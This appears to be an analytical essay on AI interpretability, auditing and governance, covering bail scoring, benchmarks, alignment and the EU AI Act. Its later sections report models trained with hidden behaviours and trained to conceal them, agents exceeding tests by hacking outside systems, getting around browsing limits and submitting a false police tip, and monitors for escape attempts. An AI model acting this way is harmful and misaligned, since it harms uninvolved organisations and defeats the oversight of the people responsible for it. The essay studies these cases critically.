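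The man himself needs to know whether the entries about him are correct, what the score leaves out and who can change it, perhaps within the few minutes of a hearing. Guidotti and colleagues say that a good explanation depends on the user's expertise and available time. Lipton sets two conditions for an explanation that lets people contest a decision. It must make clear statements that could turn out to be false, and there must be a way to change the decision if they are. "Your score is high because the form lists four prior offences" meets the first condition, because he can answer that he has two. A printout of 130 weights would be more complete but almost useless to him.

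The claim about context is right if interpretability means being able to question a decision, but it goes too far if interpretability means any understanding of a model, since people can see that a classifier is responding to snow without knowing any history.

The question "interpretability for whom?" is political because these people's interests can conflict. Lipton gives the example of FICO, an American credit scoring company that chose a fairly simple statistical model partly because people could interpret it. Borrowers who know how the score works can raise it by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount, so that they use a smaller share of their available credit. This doesn't make them more likely to repay, so the score becomes a worse predictor for the lender, and borrowers who don't know the trick are put at a disadvantage. Rudin replies that a system people can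 game was probably badly designed, and that improving a credit score ought to require becoming more creditworthy. Such a score would be better, but until someone builds it, lenders have a reason not to tell borrowers how scoring works.

### Reading the textbooks

Many choices that shape a bail or credit model come from the ideas of the field that produced it. In *Machine learning, meaning making* (2023), Campolo, Amoore and two other colleagues at Durham proposed studying those ideas in computer science textbooks and research papers, which they read for the view of the world they contain. Computer scientists often ask the group whether they can follow the mathematics, or object that a word like "bias" has a different meaning in machine learning. The group answers that such terms have no settled meaning even within computer science, and that outsiders can learn a lot from how the meanings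 shift.

Amoore and colleagues take one example from a textbook by François Chollet, the Google researcher who complained of "magic spells". Readers shuffle the labels on pictures of handwritten digits, so that a five may be labelled a three, then train a network on them. The network can still learn the nonsense labels, because a large enough model "can be trained to fit anything". Amoore and colleagues read the exercise as a fable whose moral is that one general method will suit every problem. They suggest that governments are acting on this idea when they apply machine learning to welfare or pandemics.

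Another example is dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it doesn't depend too closely on the examples it has seen. Its inventors said that a theory about the role of sex in evolution partly inspired them. Amoore and colleagues interpret dropout as picturing a world where noise and missing knowledge are useful. They add that randomness soon "suggests itself" as a way to handle political problems, but they name no official or policy that the idea influenced. Their evidence is stronger elsewhere. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, wrote that searching for a way to train one type of network led, by a "curious twist of fate", to a better way of training another. Passages like this show that the field could have developed differently, which is easy to forget once a system is in use.

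Amoore and colleagues want to extend accountability from deployed systems to the concepts behind them, such as the belief that a good model is one that works everywhere. They acknowledge that this kind of reading risks letting the builders of harmful systems "off the hook", but argue that it adds to criticism of those systems rather than replacing it. Because the texts are public, people can read them even if a company refuses to open its model. But this reading can't explain why the man in the bail hearing has a high score.

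### Models that people can read

For decisions like bail, Rudin would use models that people can read instead of trying to explain opaque ones. Many explanation methods build a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it gets the original's prediction wrong in one case in ten, and even when the two agree, they may have calculated the prediction differently. Suppose a program uses age and criminal history but not race. Because both correlate with race in American data, an imitation that used race could match the program's predictions fairly well. The explanation given to a defendant could then be that he got a high score because he is black, which would be false because the program did not use race.

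Rudin's alternative for predicting arrests is a short list of rules, which a computer finds by searching for the list that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

The number λ is the penalty for each rule added to the list. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. The method produced three rules from records in Broward County, Florida. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else, the list predicts no arrest. Rudin reports that it is about as accurate as COMPAS.

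The 22-year-old with two prior offences falls under the second rule. His lawyer can see that the prediction would change on his 24th birthday and ask the judge whether that is a good reason to keep him in jail. The developer and the regulator can read the same three rules before any court adopts them. Rudin's approach therefore answers the worries about human understanding and lateness, and largely answers "for whom?". It also makes the lack of an agreed definition less pressing, though Rudin accepts that what counts as interpretable varies by field. People still need to know the social setting, because the rules don't show whether the police treated everyone alike when they made the arrests.

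Rudin also strengthens the case against enchanted determinism. Campolo and Crawford complain that talk of superhuman accuracy makes people think they must give up explanations to get it, yet they describe trade-offs between accuracy and interpretability as "inherent", quoting a paper that Rudin co-wrote. Rudin says it is a myth that this trade-off is necessary, at least when the data consist of meaningful categories such as age and debt. If an opaque model finds a useful pattern in such data, an interpretable one can often find it too. Rudin proposes banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well or, less strictly, making organisations report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. Under either rule, a company would have to show that it needed an opaque model before it could say in its defence that nobody can explain the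 model.

Rudin's evidence is narrower than her paper's title suggests. COMPAS was designed by experts and does not use machine learning. It is opaque because it is a trade secret, and Rudin thinks people could probably interpret it if its owner published it. Image models are harder to interpret because a single pixel means nothing by itself, but Rudin argues that designers can make them somewhat interpretable without losing accuracy. Nobody has found a short list of rules that could replace a large language model.

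### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Some people would accept an opaque model if tests showed that it worked. Lipton warns that some arguments against black boxes would rule out any system able to match or surpass people at complex tasks. He also warns that making models transparent to win doctors' trust could conflict with the larger aim of improving health care. Medicine has a precedent for accepting what works without an explanation, since doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain.

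The comparison holds only if the tests are equally good, and Lipton describes a case where they were not. A model trained to predict deaths from pneumonia predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. This matched the hospital records, because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who could wait, patients with asthma would have lost the treatment that lowered their risk. A drug trial would catch such a mistake because it compares what happens to patients with and without the drug, while an accuracy score only compares predictions with old records. To test a bail program as doctors test a drug, a court would have to compare the outcomes of hearings held with and without it.

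A trial like that would make explanation much less important for deciding whether to adopt a system, and researchers wouldn't have to agree on what an explanation is. It would also produce evidence before the system was widely used. But a defendant can't learn from a good average result whether the clerk typed his record correctly, so he still needs an explanation that lets him contest his score.

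### Searching for hidden flaws before release

By 2025 the most prominent interpretability research concerned large language models, and some of the companies building them were funding it. In April that year Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay that begins from the ignorance Campolo and Crawford described. He calls this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology" and treats it as a reason to act. He points out that opacity already keeps such models out of some work, such as mortgage assessment, where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions.

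Amodei reports progress in explaining how language models work. Single units in a model usually respond to a mix of unrelated concepts, but a technique called a sparse autoencoder can find combinations of units that correspond to clearer concepts. Anthropic found more than 30 million of these "features" in one medium-sized model, though Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more. Researchers can also trace how features trigger one another. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which helps produce the answer "Austin".

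Interpretability researchers want to build something like a brain scan that finds a model's faults before release, and Anthropic aims to detect most problems reliably by 2027. In an early exercise, one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on a much larger scale. They trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a particular country, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator (Claude Haiku 4.5) then questioned each version and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. The investigator ran 16 times on each version with each set of tools.

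| What the investigator could use | Hidden behaviour found |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Conversation, plus many automatically written openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus many automatically written passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |

Interpretability tools helped with some models. Five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average when a model had learned its behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference when the model had learned from sample conversations. On models with stronger training, tools that had worked on easier models often made the results worse. Sparse autoencoders, which feature prominently in Amodei's essay, gave little benefit on any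 type of model, and the most effective tools did not use the model's internals at all.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could bring up the right evidence without helping the investigator, which sometimes neglected the tool, mistook noise for a signal or failed to draw the right conclusion. Campolo and Crawford had a similar fear, that information extracted from a machine might not inform whoever has to use it. But the investigator was a small AI model, and a stronger one or an experienced person might do better. Its task was also easier than a real inspector's in one respect, because every model had exactly one planted fault.

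Experiments like this largely answer the complaint that explanations come too late, because a company can run them before release. They also work without an agreed definition, because the task has a right answer. Amodei's essay and the published work on adversarial examples also weaken the excuse "how could we have known?" Yet in the same essay Amodei calls the progress of AI "inexorable, driven by forces too powerful to stop", which implies that nobody controls the decision to keep building, not even the companies doing it.

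The work is least useful to the people whom models classify. Developers use it to find faults in their own products. A scan that revealed a language model's secret loyalties would not show a mortgage applicant which entry in their file led to the refusal.

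## What does the argument imply for auditing and governing AI?

Campolo and Crawford propose no system for auditing AI in their 2020 paper. They end by asking whose interests enchanted determinism serves and where responsibility will rest. They had made more practical proposals three years earlier, and Campolo has since written about benchmarks and alignment, which companies use to show that a model is fit to release. None of these texts sets out a full policy, so readers have to infer much of what they imply for governments.

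### The 2017 recommendations

In the *AI Now 2017 Report*, Campolo, Sanfilippo, Meredith Whittaker and Crawford (2017) made ten recommendations on behalf of the AI Now Institute. The first was that core public agencies, such as those responsible for criminal justice, health care, welfare and education, "should no longer use 'black box' AI and algorithmic systems". This included systems that agencies had built themselves, systems licensed from vendors, and pre-trained models that nobody had reviewed. They then softened the demand, writing that because such systems raise "serious due process concerns", they should "at a minimum" be open to "public auditing, testing, and review" and subject to accountability standards.

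The AI Now Institute uses "black box" to mean "opaque to outside scrutiny", which differs from the opacity of deep learning. Crawford said that an agency could disclose how a system performs without publishing its code. COMPAS would fail the 2017 standard because its formula is secret, but a neural network that nobody can explain could meet the minimum if outsiders were free to test it.

Campolo and colleagues also wanted companies to run trials before releasing a system, publish the methods along with the results, and keep monitoring the system in different communities after release. They asked for records of where training data came from and how people had used it, and for strong standards for auditing systems "in the wild". In asking for standards, they partly acknowledged that no one had settled how to do these audits. When the AI Now Institute announced the report, it said there were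 no agreed methods for assessing where data came from or how an algorithm would affect people.

### Auditing a model that no one can explain

An auditor of a bail program can learn a lot without knowing how it calculates its scores. The auditor can check the data by comparing a sample of completed forms with court records and finding out who supplied the labels. The auditor can also check procedures by finding out who approved the program, what they tested, how often judges depart from the score, and whether anyone who complained of a mistake got it corrected.

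The auditor can also examine outcomes. Suppose that in each of two racial groups there are 1,000 people whom judges released and the police did not arrest again, and that the program had wrongly rated 30% of them high-risk in one group and 20% in the other. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is

√(0.3 × 0.7/1000 + 0.2 × 0.8/1000) ≈ 0.019.

The standard error is about two percentage points, so chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of ten. With only 50 people in each group, the standard error would be nearly nine points, and the auditor couldn't tell whether the gap was due to chance. Whoever controls the records can therefore limit what the audit can find by restricting how many the auditor sees.

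Even complete records can't show what the people whom judges kept in jail would have done if released. An outcome audit may also reveal a gap between groups without revealing which input causes it. Interpretability tools may help identify that input.

Rare failures are even harder to detect. If a system fails in a share p of cases, the chance that it passes n random tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% only when p is more than about 3/n. After 10,000 faultless tests, an auditor can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below one in 3,300. But a model that handles a million requests a day could still fail about 300 times a day, and even this estimate holds only if the tests resemble real use.

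### How much an auditor needs to see

None of these checks requires the model's parameters, but nearly all require documents that its owner holds. Recent evidence from language models is consistent with this. In the experiment with 56 deliberately flawed models, the most effective tools did not use the models' internals. The outcome of a real search in 2026 depended on which records people looked at.

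Anthropic had hired a partner to build cybersecurity tests and told Claude that it was working in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet on. In July the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts (logs of what a model wrote and did) and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The scan missed a set of transcripts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff noticed them in August while gathering material for METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident in them, from January.

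The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. METR's agreement with Anthropic ran for eight weeks and covered staff as well as transcripts.

The incident thus came to light because of the prospect of an outside audit, before the auditor had looked at anything. An auditor who received only the first 141,000 transcripts would have missed it, however well they understood the network. The wider search is reassuring, but it relied on one version of Claude to judge others. An independent auditor would want to sample the 472 million transcripts that the filter set aside.

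Independent testers may also need a less restricted model than the public gets. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5 with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off, asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test and its actions affected real people and organisations. The institute published its findings in August, eleven weeks before Anthropic published its analysis. But the institute was also accountable for its own decision to leave internet access on, which was its normal practice at the time and which it has since changed.

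### What a benchmark score settles

Most public claims about a model's quality rest on benchmarks, which each combine a fixed task, a dataset and a score. Campolo (2025), in *State-of-the-Art*, asks how this practice affects the people who follow it. The commentary traces the practice to 1969, when John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Labs, called people working on speech recognition "mad inventors" and "untrustworthy engineers" and discouraged funders from supporting them. Over the next two decades the field recovered by agreeing on shared tasks and automatic scoring, which gave funders numbers to cite.

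Researchers at first resented the funders' tests. Once they could score a new version of a model in moments, they began testing themselves as often as possible, a habit the linguist Mark Liberman compared to gambling. Campolo argues that this reduced conflict in a field prone to disputes. Two camps that disagree about how language works can set theory aside and compare their models' scores. The drawback is that a benchmark reduces what people value to "a single numerical metric".

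Campolo's example is GLUE, a set of nine language tasks whose overall score is an unweighted average. Suppose a smaller benchmark had only two tasks, grammar and drawing inferences. If model A scores 90 on grammar and 60 on inference, and model B scores 74 on both, A wins by 75 to 74. If inference counts double, B wins by 74 to 70. The ranking depends on a judgement about how much each task matters, which a leaderboard doesn't show.

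In the commentary, Campolo writes about researchers and makes no claim about regulators. One could infer that officials who accept a high score as proof of safety would also be accepting somebody's judgement about what to measure. Campolo's history gives some reason to doubt this, because distrustful outsiders first imposed scores on engineers, and a regulator who picks the test can use scores in the same way.

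It is doubtful that companies share a common test. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the 231 benchmarks that eleven developers highlighted when announcing 139 models during 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in the announcement of only one model. Developers also described the same benchmark as measuring different abilities. Industry employed 44% of all the benchmark authors, and 49% of those whose benchmarks were published in 2025.

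This fits badly with the idea that scores settle disputes. Campolo says benchmarking works best when everyone accepts one benchmark, but the developers making these announcements mostly don't. Baack and colleagues conclude that the scores serve as "flexible narrative devices" for telling a story of progress. The problem for a regulator who relied on them would be less a false consensus than the first step of enchanted determinism, in which a maker shows success on a task it chose. The study covers announcements but not model cards, the longer technical documents where developers report many safety tests. It also can't show what regulators read or how much weight they give it.

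### Alignment and the question of control

Benchmarks measure how good a model is, while alignment is supposed to make it good in the right way. In *Desired behaviors*, Schwerzmann and Campolo (2025) ask how alignment came to seem the obvious ethical goal for AI, and they find four senses of the word.

The oldest sense of "alignment" is a technical one from machine translation, where researchers "align" the words of a sentence with the words of its translation. The second sense concerns pre-training, in which a language model learns from a huge collection of writing to predict the next piece of text. The model picks up "is" norms, the statistical patterns in that writing. Those patterns can produce fluent falsehoods, which people call hallucinations because they expected the truth. Alignment here refers to the gap between what the training rewarded and what users wanted.

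Developers try to close the gap with "ought" norms through fine-tuning, further training that adapts a model to particular uses. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. They wrote good answers for the model to imitate and ranked its attempts. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings, and its scores guided the rest of the training. Companies commonly sum up the values they want as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Anthropic's researchers justified the list partly by calling it "simple and memorable".

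In the last sense, alignment means keeping a superintelligent AI from destroying humanity. Schwerzmann and Campolo think this vision puts mere survival ahead of any richer idea of what AI should be for, and treats AI as a force that people can at best contain.

They object that alignment treats ethics as correcting unwanted behaviour, though they don't dismiss it as a smokescreen. Developers discover a fault, name a value that would have ruled it out, and train the model towards that value. The values are too bland to oppose, and the company decides what counts as desirable. In their words, alignment "technologically pacifies conflicts over values", taking political questions, such as who should have power over these models and how society wants to live with them, out of democratic debate.

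The arithmetic of a reward model gives that phrase a precise meaning. A standard formula sets the chance that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B at

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the answers' scores. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer a blunt answer because it is honest, and 40% prefer a gentle one because it is kind. The formula then puts the blunt answer ahead by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. Training that only maximised the score would make the model blunt every time. Nobody has persuaded the 40%, and the number keeps no trace of their reason.

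The claim about politics has less support. Schwerzmann and Campolo work from technical papers and philosophy, and identify no public decision that alignment prevented or replaced. They could criticise OpenAI's choices in detail because OpenAI had published its instructions to labellers. Opponents can argue more easily with a written list of values, even a bland one, than with unstated norms.

Alignment researchers can fairly reply that better control removes an excuse for avoiding responsibility, since Matthias's responsibility gap arises when people lose control of a machine. Better control also makes political choices effective, because a law forbidding a behaviour will achieve little if developers can't make their models comply.

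An AI system can pose this hazard without being superintelligent. When Anthropic altered a transcript from one of the hacking incidents to make it clearer that the setting was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of harm and still took offensive actions. The company has since installed a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the classifier blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person.

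Schwerzmann and Campolo could accept all of this, because control is about whether a model does what its developer wants, and they are asking who gets to decide what it should do. The two sides disagree about whether work on control draws attention away from that question.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, tests both positions. It covers cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to get round limits on its browsing tool. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic had notified each agency and briefed the White House, and it described the effects as minimal. It didn't name the organisations,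 partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police learned of this 81 days later, on 7 October, when Anthropic told them. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they then found the tip in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026) reports their complaint that nobody had informed them for months, and The Business Times quoted them calling the delay "unacceptable".

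The case supports the alignment researchers, because no one at Anthropic wanted the police to receive a false tip, and a model that reliably stopped at such forms would not have sent it. The company called most of the behaviour in the report "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it should stop, and said it was changing Claude's training.

But "persistence" is an odd word for what happened in Philadelphia. Haiku's job was to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On a page that collects murder tips, submitting a tip is an obvious task to make up. People had decided to let a model practise on live websites whose owners had not agreed to it, and a better-behaved model would still have been practising on the police site. Schwerzmann and Campolo's worry applies here, because the phrase "unintended model actions" draws attention to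 Claude's conduct and away from that decision.

The most effective remedy was turning off live internet access, which had little to do with Claude's values. Anthropic did this for all its internal evaluations until it is confident that it can monitor its agents. *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news story, adds that the company found the new cases during a review it had begun in July, and that it still considers its alignment training insufficient for skills such as search and computer use. Managers could have turned the internet off in June without understanding the model any better, so the failure of control was largely theirs and of an ordinary kind.

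The delay also had ordinary causes. Part of the 81 days went to finding the tip and part to reporting it. Better monitoring would shorten the search, but only a deadline would shorten the reporting, because Anthropic chose when to disclose.

### What the European Commission can demand

The European Union has gone furthest in taking such choices away from developers. Its AI Act has applied to general-purpose models (models that can do many different tasks) since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce those rules on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, ask for access to the source code, and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. It can also restrict a model's sale or order a recall. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported in August 2026.

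These powers come much closer than company announcements to the public "auditing, testing, and review" recommended in 2017, because the regulator chooses the test. But the results go to officials, who must protect trade secrets, so these are still not public audits.

It is less clear that the Act covers what happened in 2026. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the transcripts at issue came from tests. The exemption seems less likely to apply to Haiku 4.5, which had been on sale for months. An early answer may come from the Commission. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after both disclosed that their agents had hacked other organisations' systems.

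The Act also requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, meaning events that cause death, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to health, property or the environment. A false tip that ends up in a spam folder doesn't meet this definition. The reports also go to regulators, not to those affected, so even a police force in Europe would have had no right under this rule to hear about the tip sooner.
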